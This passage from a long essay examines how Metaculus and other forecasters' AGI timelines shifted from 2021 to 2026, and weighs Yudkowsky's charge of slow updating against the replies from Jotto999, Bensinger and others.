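He had also said that a gold medal won without solving the hardest problems would change his view somewhat less. That happened in 2025, when neither system solved problem 6, the hardest under his rule. The winners were also two of the best-funded laboratories in the world, which is consistent with Christiano's account of AI progress.

### Yudkowsky's essay on biology-inspired timelines

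The debate was about takeoff, but Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, from December 2021, was about when AGI would arrive. MIRI describes it as a fictional dialogue arguing against methods such as Cotra's "biological anchors". Cotra had used quantities such as the computation done by a brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train a human-level system, and then estimated when somebody could afford that much. Her median for transformative AI was around 2050.

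Yudkowsky objected that brains and AI programs use computation so differently that the computation a brain uses reveals little about how much an AI program needs. In September he had made a similar point about the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 had projected the growth of computing power well. Yudkowsky thought Moravec's dates for human-level AI failed because they left out the algorithms. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied on 23 December. According to MIRI's summary, he argued that Moravec's predictions look good in hindsight and that Cotra's report offers a soft upper bound on the date, not a point estimate. If Karnofsky is right about the report, Yudkowsky's essay criticises a more precise claim than the report makes.

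Yudkowsky declined to give his own date. He considered naming years a harmful mental habit, and feared that any probabilities he stated would be worse than the intuitions behind them. But he acknowledged that his outward behaviour seemed to reveal a distribution with a median "well before 2050".

That probably puts him earlier than the Metaculus community, whose latest known median was 2047 for the weak question and probably in the later 2050s for the strong one. He named neither a year nor a set of tests, so the size of the gap is unknown. Christiano gave a more specific forecast, a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040, which implies a median after 2040.

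Inferring a forecast from someone's behaviour is also risky. In September, Cotra misread the odds of a bet Yudkowsky had made with the economist Bryan Caplan, and concluded that he gave more than a two-thirds chance of doom by 2030. Rob Bensinger of MIRI added a correction to the log on 25 November.

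## The fall of 2022 and the charge of slow updating

In April 2022 the weak question's median fell by about six years. Yudkowsky thought the fall was overdue because forecasters had waited for evidence they should not have needed. Whether that criticism is fair depends on what they could have known in 2021, and the evidence they had then about their own record mostly counted against it.

### The forecasters' record in 2021

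Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, collected all 259 of Metaculus' AI questions in 2021 to see how well the community had forecast. Dillon used the community forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer could have become obvious.

Forty-one of the resolved questions asked whether some development would happen by a deadline. The community's probabilities implied that about 17 of these events would happen, and 11 did. If the probabilities were right and the questions were independent, there would be a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer happening. But a slow few months in AI research can cause many events to miss their deadlines together, so the true chance is higher. Dillon saw only weak evidence that forecasters expected too much progress.

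The forecasts on 16 questions about quantities did not err mainly in one direction. Eight results suggested faster or less safe progress than forecast, and eight suggested the opposite. But the forecasters were far too sure of their numbers. Fourteen of the 16 results fell outside the middle 50% of the forecast range, when only about eight should have. If the ranges were well judged and the questions independent, at least 14 misses would happen about once in 480 tries.

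The questions most like the AGI ones asked for a date, and they are the hardest to learn from. Only seven of 41 had resolved, six of them earlier than forecast. When most questions concern distant events, the first to resolve will mostly be the ones that came early, so these results alone don't show that forecasters were slow. Dillon therefore looked at the open questions too. The community had given five of the 41 at least a 75% chance of resolving by then, and only two had, though a third perhaps should have. The sample may also omit events that had already happened, because Metaculus had a backlog of overdue AI questions. One author promised to resolve up to 40 of them within weeks and had not done so 18 months later.

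The yes-or-no questions also had short horizons, all under a year with a median of 77 days. Some forecasts of progress failed for trivial reasons, such as nobody attempting a benchmark, or a team meeting the target but not submitting the work to a journal. Delays like these matter a great deal over 77 days but hardly at all over 20 years. Dillon's results are therefore weak evidence about AGI dates, but a forecaster who took them seriously in 2021 had a slight reason to move their AGI forecast later.

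Forecasters on the site Hypermind made the opposite mistake. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had commissioned them to predict the best score on each of four benchmarks by the end of June 2022, and he published their forecasts in August 2021.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU (the strong question's knowledge test) | 57% | 68% |
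| Something-Something V2 (recognising actions in video) | 73% | 75% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the system) | 70% | 67% |

The forecast for mathematics was off by a huge margin, but nobody knew this until after the Metaculus median had fallen. The error on MMLU was visible sooner. Gopher's score of 60% in December 2021 had already passed the forecast for June 2022, so anyone who compared the two at the end of 2021 had reason to think that forecasts of progress in language models were too slow, but not that forecasts for robots or video games were.

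The closest thing to a criticism of slow timelines from 2021 is Yudkowsky's December essay, which criticized Cotra's report. He later summarized his answer to her as, roughly, that nobody knew when AGI would arrive, that her premises were false, and that if he had to name a direction of error, her timelines were too long. His well-known complaints about Metaculus date from April and May 2022, after the median had begun to fall.

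### The fall and the new forecasters

Leong reported the weak question's new median of 2036 and attributed the change to recent research, pointing to four papers that an anonymous writer had listed on the forum LessWrong. A commenter suggested that forecasters might have been reacting to PaLM, a large language model that Google had announced that month, and treating it as the equivalent of GPT-4, which had not yet been released. The median kept falling and was apparently November 2032 by 19 April.

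Meanwhile, the number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 in a month, with about 60 of the newcomers arriving within a few days. The commenter who noticed the surge thought publicity on LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten had brought them in, but could not tell whether they had read the papers carefully or had panicked and followed the crowd.

If none of the first 284 forecasters had updated their forecasts, the weighting formula Metaculus used would have given the 70 newcomers about 87% of the weight. The community median would then have been very close to the newcomers' own median, and the fall from 2042 to 2036 could have reflected only the difference between the two groups.

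Some existing forecasters did revise, however. David Johnston, commenting on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, reported forecasting 2034 when the community forecast was 2042, then moving to 2026 in May because of Gato, a single DeepMind model that could chat, play Atari games and control a robot arm. Johnston's main doubt had been whether anyone would bother to combine language and game playing in one system, and Gato removed it. The revision was a sensible response to the question's wording, but it reflected a smaller discovery about AGI than an eight-year shift might suggest.

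Johnston also deferred somewhat to the community forecast. If others did the same, newcomers could have moved the median first through their own forecasts and then by influencing existing users. Sorting the forecasts by when each user joined would separate the two groups but would not remove that influence.

### When the strong median turned

The strong question's median fell too, but readers of its graph later disagreed about when the fall began. Gwern dated it to December 2021 but found that puzzling, since the obvious causes, such as PaLM, Gato and the image generator DALL-E 2, all came in the spring of 2022. Dsj suggested the cause was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers had begun to notice the technique around then. Another reading of the graph was that the median rose slowly, dropped steeply once early in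 2022, and changed little afterwards.

The few dated values slightly favour the later turn. In a comment on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Rob Bensinger wrote that the strong median moved from 2052 to 2035 after Yudkowsky's December essay. The Decoder put it at mid-2057 in spring 2022. If the median was 2052 in December and 2057 in the spring, it was still rising in early 2022. But Bensinger didn't say when the median was 2052, so the two values may simply conflict.

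The predicted date also depends on which forecasts the line is fitted to. Gabe M's line through the whole series predicted AGI in October 2025. A line through only the forecasts from 2022 onwards fell by 16 years per year and predicted AGI on 31 October 2023. Both dates passed with the question still open.

### Yudkowsky's charge and the rule behind it

On 18 April 2022 Yudkowsky responded to the fall in the weak median by complaining of "watching others slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". He wondered whether a prediction of Metaculus's forecast in three years' time might be saner than its current forecast. On 12 May, after Gato's release and another fall of similar size, he added that he had not updated at all.

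The rule behind the charge is that a forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster expects to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose someone gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040 and is 80% sure of saying 40% next year. If x is the probability they would hold in the remaining 20% of cases, then

0.30 = 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × x,

and x is −0.10. A probability of minus 10% is impossible. Even if the remaining case ruled out AGI by 2040 completely, today's figure would have to be at least 32%. A forecaster who notices this should raise the estimate now and not wait for next year's news.

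Under this rule, Bayesians can sometimes predict the direction of their next update, but the average change they expect must be zero. For example, a forecaster at 30% can be 80% sure of rising to 35% if there is a 20% chance of falling to 10%. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* therefore slightly overstates the rule when it says, as people often do, that Bayesians cannot predict the direction of their next update.

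A forecaster who makes no mistake can still revise in the same direction several times in a row. Such a forecaster might start with even odds on fast and slow progress, and each year see a result that is twice as likely under one view as under the other. Four results in a row for fast progress would raise its probability from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89% and 94%. In hindsight the forecaster seems to have updated too slowly, but before each result the expected change was zero. The chance of four rises in a row is about 10%, and the chance of four moves in the same direction, up or down, is about 21%. Anyone who looks for slow updating among the many forecasts that have moved will therefore find some runs like these.

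To prove that updates were predictable, a critic would need to say in advance which way the probability would move on average, and be right more often than chance over many cases. The weak question is also a poor example of steady movement, because its median rose from 2032 to 2047 before it fell. A critic who predicted in February 2021 that the median would move earlier would have looked wrong for over a year.

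A median date also need not obey the rule. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AGI will arrive in 2075 and a 40% chance that it will arrive in 2035, and expects to learn next year which is right. The median is 2075, and next year it will either stay there or move to 2035. The forecaster knows that any change will be to an earlier date but has done nothing wrong, because today's 40% for 2035 is the probability-weighted average of the 100% or 0% it will become. If the two chances were reversed, the median would be 2035 and could only move later.

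The charge would be stronger if it concerned the community's probability of AGI by a fixed year. Even then, changes in who was forecasting could make the combined figure move predictably while each forecaster followed the rule. A reader who relies on the combined figure could still fairly complain, since anyone who could foresee its movements could improve on it.

### Jotto999's reply

Jotto999, a pseudonymous Metaculus user, answered Yudkowsky on 20 May 2022 in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. Jotto999 argued that to earn credit, a forecaster must make forecasts that are recorded in advance, clear enough that people will agree on the outcome, numerical, and numerous enough to rule out luck. Yudkowsky had published no such forecast of AGI. Jotto999 compared him to a financial pundit who keeps warning of trouble, insists that nobody can time a recession, and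 takes credit whenever the market falls.

Yudkowsky had explained in his December essay that he distrusted explicit numbers. Jotto999 replied that uncertainty was a reason to submit a wide curve rather than none. Setting the sliders on the question page would have taken little effort, and Yudkowsky was already following the field closely enough to comment on each change.

In the comments, Yudkowsky pointed out that his April remark had implied another move within three years, and that a second move of about the same size had come within a month. He claimed this as "a successful advance prediction, if something of a meta one". Eli Tyre objected that if the median had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, and everyone would probably have forgotten the remark.

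A commenter called artifex thought the prediction was too easy to deserve credit. The median on the general AI question was so volatile that artifex gave an 80% chance of a five-year fall within three years and an 85% chance of a five-year rise. Both soon happened, as the median rose from June 2036 at one point in July 2022 to July 2043 in September, then fell to March 2038 some time later.

That is a strong objection to claiming credit for a move within one month, but the net change over the three years Yudkowsky had mentioned favours him more. By 2025 the weak median was at least five years earlier than in April 2022 and the strong median more than 20 years earlier, which volatility alone would not have guaranteed. But he gave no size or probability for the change, so this counts as a single correct prediction about which of two directions the forecasts would move.

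Bensinger offered the fullest defence, arguing that Yudkowsky had said that one unusually difficult forecast was wrong, which he could do without being a better forecaster in general. Bensinger at first accepted that Yudkowsky had not stated his disagreement clearly in advance. He later withdrew this, citing the December 2021 statement that Yudkowsky's behaviour implied a median "well before 2050". Bensinger considered it useful evidence, but only enough for a very small update.

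Yudkowsky's statement sets him apart from the community more clearly on the strong question than on the weak one. If the strong median was 2052 or later at the time, he had put himself on the earlier side of it, and the community then moved towards him. The weak median was in the 2040s, which could also be described as "before 2050". His April remark was about the weak question, where the statement barely distinguishes him from the people he was criticising.

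Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, who also forecast AGI, thought the Metaculus forecast should have moved before Gato, because Gato only combined components that others had already published. He still thought it reasonable for outsiders to defer to Metaculus rather than to him or Yudkowsky. Christiano recalled saying in discussions inside OpenAI that scaling up language models had at least a 25% chance of working as well as it did, and he was fairly confident that Yudkowsky's probability had been lower. He did not expect this recollection to convince others, and like Yudkowsky's claims, it cannot be scored.

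Jotto999 and Bensinger also disagreed about whether a good record on easier questions is evidence of skill on harder ones. Jotto999 expected people who did well on three-year AI questions to have a better chance on 30-year ones. Bensinger replied that Yudkowsky regards AI progress as a series of loosely connected surprises, so success at forecasting today's systems would be little evidence of an ability to forecast AGI. That position is consistent, but it would also mean that a good record on today's AI could not support Yudkowsky's claim to know better about AGI.

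### The medians from 2023 to 2026

The medians continued to fall, with interruptions. In March 2023 Chris_Leong reported that the weak median was a little over two years away and the strong median about ten. By February 2025, according to Metaculus, the strong median was April 2030.

| Date of forecast | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | About mid-2025 | About 2033 |
| February 2025 | No dated value | April 2030 |
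| August 2025 | April 2027 | No dated value |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | No dated value | 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Both medians moved later during 2025. The median on the strong question moved by more than three years between February and October, a period of only eight months. The median on Anthony's weak question moved six months later between the end of August and the end of October. By June 2026 it had moved another eight months, to 23 June 2028. The passage of time would produce almost exactly that second shift if forecasters saw the same chance of AGI in every year.

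Individual forecasters had already changed direction by then. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, the Metaculus community was among those whose predicted dates moved later between 2025 and 2026, but every named forecaster in its comparison who revised between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date. The strong median barely moved at first. It was 2033 in February, according to 80,000 Hours, and still February 2033 on 4 September, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog. Less than eight weeks later it was November 2030.

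Forecasts of narrower achievements were also too slow. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. In August 2025, Todd made a more optimistic forecast than most, predicting that AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI reached 94% by September. The error resembles the one on MATH in Steinhardt's forecasts, and both concern benchmarks rather than the arrival of AGI.

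On 26 October 2026, neither AGI question had resolved. The median forecasts were 3 September 2027 for the weak question and 8 November 2030 for the strong one. The weak question's interquartile range began on 23 September 2026, more than a month earlier, so the community gave at least a 25% chance that a developer had already announced a qualifying system. The rules allow a system to be judged as qualifying after its announcement. Some of that probability may also have come from users who had not updated their forecasts.
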